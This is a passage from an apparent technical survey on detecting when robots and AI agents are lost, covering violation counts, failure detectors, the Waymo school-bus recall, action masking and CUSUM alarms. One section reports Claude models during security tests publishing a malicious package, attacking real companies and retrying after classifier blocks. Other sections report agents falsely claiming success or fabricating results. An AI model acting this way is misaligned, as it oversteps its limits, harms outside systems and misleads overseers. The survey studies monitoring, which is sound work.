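$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\tilde{u}_t \ne u_t\bigr],$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's command, $\tilde{u}_t$ is the command that reaches the motors, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. For the limits that the filter enforces, this is the violation rate before correction, so the filter has to record both commands. The size of each correction is also worth recording, since a request for 0.26 meters per second is less alarming than one for 0.40.

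Counting each overridden command is misleading. A controller that issues 50 commands per second and requests too much speed for two seconds produces 100 overrides, although only one thing went wrong. Counting separate episodes avoids this.

The baseline also varies with the surroundings and the controller. A kitchen full of people triggers a speed limit more often than an empty one, just as check makes illegal moves more likely in an ordinary chess game. A controller that always requests full speed and relies on the filter to slow it down has a high override rate everywhere, so the rate cannot rise much in an unfamiliar situation. If the filter fails to detect a person, it does not override the controller to slow the robot near them.

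To check whether a particular robot's overrides indicate unfamiliarity, a tester could keep the number of people and their distances constant and change only something absent from the controller's training, such as by using a new floor surface or object color.

### Failure detectors that use no rules

Robots often fail without exceeding any limit. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a controller failing in several ways at putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed at a tilt, or never left the table. A robot can fail in any of these ways while staying within its speed and force limits.

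Roboticists therefore often compute a score from the robot's observations or planned actions and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The scores rest on different ideas:

- *Action consistency over time.* A controller often plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. A detector called STAC samples many plans and measures how much the overlapping part has changed. Large changes suggest erratic behavior.
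- *Distance from training data.* Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate a second network whose weights are random, using only data from successful runs. The imitation gets worse on unfamiliar data, so the score is the error $\lVert f_{\text{random}}(x) - f_{\text{trained}}(x) \rVert^2$. Xu and colleagues' own method, logpZO, learns a transformation that turns familiar observations into standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation produces values that are unusually large.
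- *Predicted future failure.* Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, train one network to estimate risk from the current camera images and another to predict the risk after the robot's next planned actions. An alarm from either is enough. The training target is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a failed one, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

#### Detection rates and warning times

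Liu and colleagues compared these methods on several robot controllers. They also included SAFE, a classifier that reads the controller's internal activations. For each detector they report three averages:

- the balanced accuracy $A$, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm;
- the alarm time $T$, as a share of the run, where a missed failure counts as 1;
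- a combined score $W = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - T + N)$, where $N$ is the share of successful runs without an alarm.

These determine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because $N = 2W - 1 + T$ and the share of failures caught is $2A - N$. The table applies these formulas to two controllers in simulation. π0 succeeded in 80% of its runs, and π0.5 succeeded in 48% of its runs on a different set of tasks. The alarm time here covers only the failures that the detector caught.

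| Detector | Caught, π0 | False alarms, π0 | Alarm time, π0 | Caught, π0.5 | False alarms, π0.5 | Alarm time, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 94% | 79% | 19% | 75% | 64% | 13% |
| RND | 84% | 9% | 29% | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| logpZO | 84% | 12% | 35% | 70% | 15% | 37% |
| SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | 26% | 55% | 22% | 29% |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 22% | 86% | 29% | 20% |

STAC caught most failures early, but mainly because it raised an alarm in most runs. For π0, 20% of all runs failed, and only about 23% of STAC's alarms would have been correct. About 81% of ReAP's alarms would have been correct.

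How well distance from training data predicted failure depended heavily on the controller. RND caught 84% of π0's failures but only half of π0.5's. On a third controller, Fast-WAM, RND's balanced accuracy was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, while ReAP's was 0.78. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different things. Xu and colleagues also found that unfamiliar situations do not always lead to failure. Their robot sometimes folded a crumpled towel that had a spatula next to it, although its training data included neither condition.

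On a physical robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, ReAP had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for SAFE, 0.73 for logpZO and 0.63 for STAC. Folding cloth was the hardest task to monitor, and no detector scored above 0.71 on it.

The alarm times are measured from the start of the run, not from the moment the situation changes, so they are not detection delays. An alarm 20% of the way through a run is late if the robot dropped a cup at 10%. ReAP's second network can in principle give advance notice, because it evaluates the planned actions before the robot carries them out. Each evaluation took about 81 milliseconds, of which the controller itself needed 67. STAC took 224 milliseconds because it has to sample the controller repeatedly.

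None of the detectors in this comparison counts rule violations, so the comparison doesn't show how an override count would have performed on the same runs. ReAP and SAFE learn from both successful and failed runs, RND and logpZO need only successful ones, and a safety filter needs no training runs. A robot that already has a filter could log its overrides with little extra work, and a learned detector could look for failures that stay within the filter's limits.

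### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Traffic rules differ from a robot's internal limits because outsiders can see when a vehicle breaks them. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals. From September 2025 on, cameras on school buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis breaking this rule.

#### How the fault came to light

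Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software update, according to the report it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while children might still be crossing.

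The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case, in which a car slowed to five miles per hour and then drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry 25 days later. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists media reports as the trigger. During October, Waymo's engineers investigated "increased rates" of such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on a special software fix on October 30 and installed it between November 5 and 17.

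Waymo thus found the fault through the violations, but it decided to fix it 38 days after the first known case, and the last car received the fix after 56 days. In that period police issued 12 citations for the behavior, and no collisions occurred. Waymo formally declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, after updating all of them.

Stopped school buses were a familiar part of traffic, and the main change was in the cars' software. A rise in violations can therefore reveal a change in the agent as well as in its surroundings, and the two call for different responses. Avoiding certain streets might help when a place is unfamiliar, but not when an update is faulty, because the update affects the car on every street.

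A rate per encounter would have shown this more clearly than a count. Cars meet more school buses when a school year begins, so violations can rise even if the software stays the same. Waymo's recall report mentions rates but gives no figures, and the published counts do not include the number of buses that the cars passed correctly.

#### After the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. It declined to suspend service near schools. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. Five came after Waymo told the district in a November 5 letter that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of these five may have involved cars still waiting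 for the update, but that can't explain the violations that continued after the December recall. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

One of the later violations had a different cause, a wrong answer from a human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

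A validator that trusted the assistant's answer could not have prevented this. It would have checked the action against the state as the car perceived it, $\hat{s}$, and driving on was within the human limits $C(\hat{s})$ but not within $C(s)$. The car's records would show a stop, a question and a permitted action, while the cameras on the bus recorded a violation. The most useful warning in this case was the question, because it came before the breach.

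In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced their rate. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and about 50 weeks between the end of the update and the new inquiry. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period and the weekly number had never changed, about 86% would have come after the fix. A smaller majority would be consistent with a substantial improvement, though school holidays and changes in the size of the fleet complicate the comparison.

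Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). But citations miss some violations, including the first known one. An overseer who relied on citations would have recorded the start of the problem on September 25, three days late.

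## When an agent is lost but breaks no rule, or breaks rules for other reasons

Rule violations are weak evidence that an agent is lost if many lost agents break no rule, or if competent agents often break rules because a tool is faulty or a task is hard.

### Failures without an error

SILENT-Bench is a collection of customer-service runs built to study silent failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the company's database ends in the right state, whatever the agent tells the customer.

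For each failed run, the researchers used replay to look for the step that made failure unavoidable:

1. They apply the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database and record the result.
2. They replay the agent's own changes in order and check after each one whether the correct changes could still produce that result.
3. They label the first change after which this is impossible as the *decisive step*.
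4. If no such change exists, they label the point where the agent gave up.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step. In the others, the agent did nothing irreversible but left the task unfinished. In one airline run, the agent made two valid calls, looking up the customer's details and then transferring the customer to a human, but did not change the reservation. In a retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an invented order number, #W0000000, and the environment returned a message that the order was not found. A validator would have recorded a violation only in the retail run.

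The researchers then tested how well several signals separate failed runs from successful ones. One signal is the distance between the agent's activations and those in successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert,$$

where $h_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers in the model's last layer just before it acts at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these numbers in successful runs. A run's score is its largest $z_t$.

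| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval | Runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 0.684 | 0.563–0.805 | 165 | 21 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 660 | 64 |
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 660 | 64 |
| Activation distance, only runs without tool errors | 0.624 | 0.523–0.720 | 135 | 62 |

The figure for tool errors comes from a different, smaller set of runs, so it is not directly comparable with the next two figures. Activation distance scored 0.781 on that smaller set, still higher than tool errors, but with only 21 successful runs the difference could be due to chance. Tool errors also only approximate rule violations, because the researchers identified them by words such as "not found" or "denied" in the tool's reply.

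In runs without tool errors, a count of errors is by definition no better than guessing. Activation distance also did much worse on these runs, which suggests that the two signals partly overlap. A language model that read the transcripts of all the runs called 99% of them failures, and its confidence in that verdict was no better than guessing at separating failures from successes (AUROC 0.433). Successful and failed runs can end with the same polite transfer to a human.

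These agents used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in the larger set. Other agents also fail silently, and often claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of completion. Typically, the agent read information from the apps, changed nothing and reported that the task was done. Such an agent can fail without attempting anything forbidden.

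Silent failures can also last a long time in daily use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. People looking at its output discovered roughly 70% of its silent failures, which had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the most dangerous kind, the language model turned an error message into plausible text, so the user never saw a recognizable error.

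### Edits that land in the wrong place

Suppose a coding agent reads a file, and someone then adds a line at the top. If the agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 using the old line numbers, the edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the tool reports success.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often this happens using 640 edits to 224 Python files. He first constructed the correct edited file, so he could tell exactly when an edit had gone wrong. He then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying each edit.

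| How the edit identifies its target | Correct | Refused | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spaces | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |

Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

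The format of the edit therefore determines whether an outdated view of the file produces a silent failure or a rule violation. An edit that quotes code no longer in the file is an inadmissible action, which a monitor can count and the agent can correct. However, exact matching also rejects many edits whose target is still easy to find. Approximate matching avoids this, but its rate of silent errors rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when an edit had several parts. Althoubi's tool, which requires a minimum amount of matching code and rejects ambiguous matches, misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials.

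### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. A well-known early example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

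Running and jumping are legal everywhere in CoinRun, so the agent's violation rate was zero before and after the change. The chess transformer also made mostly legal moves in unfamiliar positions, but many were poor, and a chess engine could detect the decline. The CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles well, so measuring its skill would not have revealed the problem either. An overseer would have had to check whether the agent collected the coin.

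### How engineering removes the signal

Developers have good reasons to prevent rule violations, but some methods remove the evidence of confusion and leave the confusion in place.

A common method in games is *action masking*, which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyzed mathematically and tested. The program sets the probability of every illegal action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's original probability for action $a$, the new probability of a legal action is

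$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha(s)}, \qquad \alpha(s) = \sum_{b \in L(s)} \pi(b \mid s).$$

Here $\alpha(s)$ is the total probability the agent gave to legal actions before masking. After masking, the agent's violation rate is zero in every state.

*Constrained decoding* applies the same idea to language models. At each step, it removes every token that could not lead to an output in the required format (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*). This eliminates malformed actions, but an ordinary format rule does not prevent the other kinds of violation, such as booking a flight for a past date.

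Some harnesses correct an action after the model proposes it. The harness that Xu, Wen and Li built blocks actions, fixes unambiguous mistakes, and looks for runs in which every action is valid but the agent repeats itself or makes no progress. They developed it using the failures of one small model, and it raised accuracy in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment. These results make developers likely to use such harnesses. As with the repair layers for tool calls, the warning then appears only in a log of the model's original proposals.

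An agent can also write code that suppresses errors. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes how Meta's Llama 4 Maverick guessed that a database column was called "age" when its name was "AGE_YRS". The model's code checked whether the column existed or caught the resulting error, so the program ran without reporting an error and could return an average of 0.0. Less cautious code would have produced an error message that identified the problem.

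#### Penalties for illegal actions

Training an agent with penalties for illegal actions can make it avoid those actions even where they are legal. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a game in which an agent can descend only at a staircase. Early in training, the agent tries to descend in corridors and fails, so training makes descending less likely. The same network parameters control its behavior at staircases, so descending becomes less likely there too, before the agent has reached one.

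For simplified networks, the researchers proved that after $T$ training steps the probability of descending at a staircase $s^*$ is at most

$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible actions and $K_T$ is the accumulated effect of training in other places. With ten actions and $K_T = 5$, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.07%. An agent that walks back and forth beside a staircase because of this breaks no rule. Language-model agents trained with penalties for bad format might similarly avoid a rarely needed tool, but the experiments covered only games.

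### Measuring legal probability before masking

An overseer can keep the benefits of masking and still monitor the agent by recording the original proposal or, better, the legal probability $\alpha$. Suppose an agent has three legal moves, A, B and C, in each of two states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability of A, B, C | 68.6%, 19.6%, 9.8% | 21%, 6%, 3% |
| Original probability of illegal moves | 2% | 70% |
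| Legal probability $\alpha$ | 98% | 30% |
| Probability of A, B, C after masking | 70%, 20%, 10% | 70%, 20%, 10% |

The masked outputs are identical in both states, so measuring the agent's uncertainty after masking would not distinguish them. Its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 1.16 bits in each. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy in tests on a system that recommends web services, so a masked model can look more certain than it was.

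If the agent samples moves from its original probabilities, its violation rate in each state is $1 - \alpha$, which is 2% in state 1 and 70% in state 2. Averaging $1 - \alpha$ over many steps estimates the same rate as counting illegal proposals, but with less random variation.

The difference matters more for an agent that always proposes its most likely move. If the 70% in state 2 is spread evenly over 20 illegal moves, each has a probability of 3.5%, and move A is still the most likely at 21%. The agent proposes A in both states, so a log of original proposals contains no violation and only $\alpha$ distinguishes the states.

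A chess experiment in *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) indicates how low $\alpha$ can be. Qin and Zhang had a small language model predict 6,005 moves from 100 games and measured how many bits a computer would need to store the moves using its predictions. Restricting the predictions to legal moves saved 3.283 bits per move. A saving of $b$ bits corresponds to a total probability of $2^{-b}$ on legal moves, so the unrestricted model had typically given them only about 10% ($2^{-3.283} \approx 0.10$). With the restriction, it could never have made an illegal move.

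#### Reasons for a low legal probability

A low $\alpha$ can reflect a preference for another format instead of confusion. Reddy, Walker and colleagues asked a model to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and answer in JSON, which begins with a curly bracket. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is 14" gives the bracket a low probability even if it can solve the equation. An overseer should compare $\alpha$ with its usual value at the same point in the output, or measure it only where the content matters, such as at the name of a tool.

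Forcing the format can also cause mistakes. In this example, constrained decoding produced 27, the value of $2x - 1$, instead of 14. When Reddy, Walker and colleagues let the model write a free draft before producing the JSON, it answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, drafting first raised a small model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. A draft makes the required format more likely, so a low $\alpha$ after a draft may be a better sign of real confusion.

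For agents that trained with a mask, $\alpha$ may mean very little. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that such an agent never learns to tell legal actions from illegal ones, because the mask does this for it, so its legal probability could be low even in familiar states. To fix this, they also train the network to predict which actions are legal. The agent scored 43.2 when these predictions replaced the true mask, compared with 43.9 when it used the true mask. An overseer could count how often the predictions disagree with the validator, which would restore a signal that the mask had removed.

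### Harder tasks and faulty equipment

Violations can become more common because an agent's work gets harder, as they do in chess positions with check. In the smaller set of SILENT-Bench runs, the tool-error rate was 44% on airline tasks and 72% on retail tasks. Retail tasks were also harder for Llama-3.1-8B, which completed 5 of 115 retail tasks and 16 of 50 airline tasks. If the retail share of a company's work rose from 20% to 80%, the overall error rate would rise from about 50% to 66%, even if the rate for each kind of task stayed the same. Tracking the error rate separately for each kind would avoid a false alarm.

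Faulty tools can cause errors that are not the agent's fault, but they can also mislead an agent without causing any visible error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with realistic tool faults and found that 6% to 26% of affected runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it never obtained. In those runs, the agent usually accepted the bad data at once, without a retry that a monitor could have noticed.

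Newer models have the same weakness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested three of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools that returned faulty data without an error message. Without protection, the models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of affected runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often. When the harness checked the data and enforced the result of the check, they still gave wrong answers in 33.9% of these runs.

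Problems in the software that runs a model can also look like mistakes by the model. Llama-3.1 can write tool calls in two formats, but Naagarajan and Streif's first parser recognized only one, so it classified every tool call as a message to the customer until they corrected it. They also found that the standard prompt template for Google's Gemma 2 leaves out the list of tools, so they put the list in the first user message. Otherwise, the model would have had to call tools without a list of them.

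An overseer can check for problems with the agent, its tools or the software that runs it by having the agent repeat a fixed set of familiar tasks. If violations have increased on those tasks too, such a problem is the likely cause. If they have not, an unfamiliar situation is a more plausible explanation.

### Capable agents that cross a limit

A capable agent may also break a rule because this helps it complete a task. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret text on a machine in a fictional scenario. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

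Something went wrong before the harm in every incident, but a violation count would not always have registered it:

- *Claude Mythos 5* decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, in the hope that its target would install it. From about action 85, it tried many email providers in order to open an account, and then looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one. It published the package about 1,300 actions later, and 15 real systems installed it. The refused sign-ups were inadmissible actions, so a count could have given an early warning.
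- *An internal research model* lost access to its target when the test environment shut the target down. It noticed this at action 486 and started breaking into unrelated systems at action 772. The only early sign was a failed connection, which many error counts exclude as a technical fault.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked its intended target without success for about 1,800 actions. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it within a few actions. Failed attempts are normal in a security test, so the number of errors would probably not have stood out.
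- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The first failed command was a harness fault rather than a mistake by the agent, but it was the clearest reason to call a person.

A simple constraint check would have given a stronger warning than any of these signs. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access, so a program could have treated every outside connection as a violation. The program would have raised an alarm at action 30 of the Mythos 5 run, 1,365 actions before the model began publishing the package. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person would probably have had time to intervene.

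Anthropic also tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding product. It would have rejected 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in another way.

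#### Confused or reckless

Anthropic changed its view of whether the models had simply misunderstood their situation. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure. The models had read that they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to believe the systems they found were simulated. The September assessment instead attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

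The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Other copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it continued about as often as without that evidence. An explicit statement that the host was on the live internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

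Whether access was permitted affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether the company was real. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading.

The models were also in an unusual situation. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A violation here could mean that the agent is confused, that it is willing to cause harm to finish its task, or both. An overseer can learn more by giving the agent the missing information and seeing whether it stops.

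Stating the limits in advance would help both the agent and a validator. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to contact, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%, so an instruction alone is not a reliable barrier. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, but Claude Opus 5 still took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

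A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. When the researchers removed this reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Checking the destination of each network connection would not have depended on the model's explanation.

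## Turning a count of violations into an alarm

The simplest alarm stops an agent after a fixed number of errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that stopped a run at the second rejected or failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the monitor stopped 186 of 475 tasks. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance, although some of the gap may be due to variation between runs.

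An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of violations doesn't account for how common violations are in normal work or how many legal actions lie between them. Two violations in five actions are stronger evidence of trouble than two in 200. A better alarm uses every action as evidence, including the legal ones.

### The CUSUM procedure

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires two violation rates: $p_0$ in normal operation and a higher rate $p_1$ under distribution shift. The procedure has four steps:

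1. Record $x_t = 1$ if action $t$ is a violation and $x_t = 0$ if it is legal.
2. Give a violation the score $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, which is positive, and a legal action the score $\ln\bigl((1-p_1)/(1-p_0)\bigr)$, which is negative.
3. Add the score to a running sum, and set the sum to zero if it would fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$.

If $\ell(x_t)$ is the score of action $t$, the sum is

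$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is under shift than in normal operation. The likelihood ratios of independent actions multiply, so their logarithms add. Without the floor at zero, a thousand legal actions would push the sum so low that it would take a long time to rise again after a later shift.

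Claude Opus 4.6's illegal-move rates in chess, 2.2% in familiar positions and 72% in random ones, give a concrete example. An illegal move adds $\ln(0.72/0.022) \approx 3.49$ to the sum, and a legal move subtracts 1.25. With the threshold $h = \ln 1000 \approx 6.91$, five moves might go like this:

| Move | Result | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Illegal | +3.49 | 3.49 |
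| 3 | Legal | −1.25 | 2.24 |
| 4 | Illegal | +3.49 | 5.73 |
| 5 | Illegal | +3.49 | 9.21 (alarm) |

A single illegal move never triggers this alarm, but two in a row always do.

### False alarms and detection delay

With an alarm threshold of $h$, false alarms in normal operation are on average at least $e^h$ actions apart, so a threshold of $\ln 1000$ guarantees an average of at least 1,000 actions between them. This is because a likelihood ratio that starts at 1 keeps an average value of 1 as long as nothing has changed, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, and CUSUM in effect starts one new attempt to reach 1,000 at every action. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how in 1971 he built the first theory of worst-case detection around the average number of actions between false alarms and showed that CUSUM is close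 to optimal.

The speed of detection depends on how quickly the sum rises after a shift. Its average rise per action is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are:

$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the average score is negative before a change and positive after it. In the chess example, the average is −1.15 per move in familiar positions and +2.16 in random ones. The detection delay is approximately $h/D$, where $h$ is the threshold and $D$ is the average score after the change.

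The table applies this formula to three pairs of rates, all with $h = \ln 1000$. The last row uses the invalid tool calls that Shan and colleagues counted in successful and failed runs of a coding agent.

| Comparison | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $D$ | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, familiar and random positions | 2.2% | 72% | 2.16 | 3 moves |
| Chess, familiar and near-familiar positions | 2.2% | 17% | 0.21 | 33 moves |
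| Coding, successful and failed runs | 6.2% | 8.2% | 0.0031 | 2,250 actions |

The chess delays hold only for a game in which every position is as strange as those in the test, because Pleiss and colleagues measured violation rates on separate positions. In such a game, an overseer would notice random positions almost at once, but might need most of the game to notice near-familiar ones.

The coding detector is too slow to help within a single run. Failed runs average 30 actions, and the delay is about as long as 75 of them. But that delay is based on a comparison of outcomes rather than of familiar and unfamiliar situations, and a real shift may raise the violation rate much more. When researchers merged a household agent's 13 tools into five, even the version that coped best had a violation rate of about 38%. If a shift raised the coding agent's rate from 6.2% to 38%, the delay would be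 about 16 actions.

The delay of 2,250 actions is also partly due to an overcautious threshold. When $p_0$ and $p_1$ are this close, false alarms are much rarer than the guarantee requires. Under a standard approximation, which treats the sum as a continuous random drift, they occur several hundred thousand actions apart. By the same approximation, lowering the threshold until false alarms occur about once every 1,000 actions would cut the delay to about 300 actions. That is still ten runs, but the shorter delay could help an overseer who adds up the evidence across all the runs in a deployment.

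#### What makes detection slow

Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay in detecting a shift. According to *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), the delay for any fixed rise in the average of a bounded quantity grows only with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms. In the chess example, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 moves between false alarms would double the delay from about 3 moves to about 6. Small shifts take much longer to detect. When the violation rates before and after the shift are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the delay.

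A poor statistical model of the data also slows detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts inventing facts partway through an answer. A version that assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 measured quantities took 41 tokens to raise an alarm. A version that learned its scores from data took 11 to 13 in the cases it caught. A record of violations is easier to model because each entry is 0 or 1.

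Many agent runs are too short for evidence to build up. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on successful runs to predict each next step, and used CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. In 1,882 runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor caught none of those. It caught 51% of the failures that continued for at least nine steps, but those were only 7% of failures. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of all failures.

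### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if shifts are rare. Suppose 1% of runs involve a shift, and the detector raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 5% of normal ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 are shifted, and 9 of them trigger an alarm. The 990 normal runs produce about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of all alarms are correct:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15.$$

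An alarm in this example has a likelihood ratio of $0.90/0.05 = 18$. The odds of a shift before the alarm are 1 to 99, and the alarm multiplies them by 18. For half of the alarms to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99, which would require a false alarm rate of only 0.9% in normal runs.

When the shift is large, a higher CUSUM threshold can reduce false alarms without delaying detection much. For a threshold $h$, the chance of a false alarm in a normal run of $n$ actions is at most $n e^{-h}$. With $h = \ln 1000$ and 30 actions, this bound is 3%. Raising the threshold to $\ln 100{,}000$ lowers the bound to 0.03%, and about 97% of alarms would then be correct if the detector still caught 90% of shifts. The higher threshold adds about 2 moves to the delay in random chess positions, but about 1,500 actions in the comparison of coding runs.

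#### Rules that flag normal work

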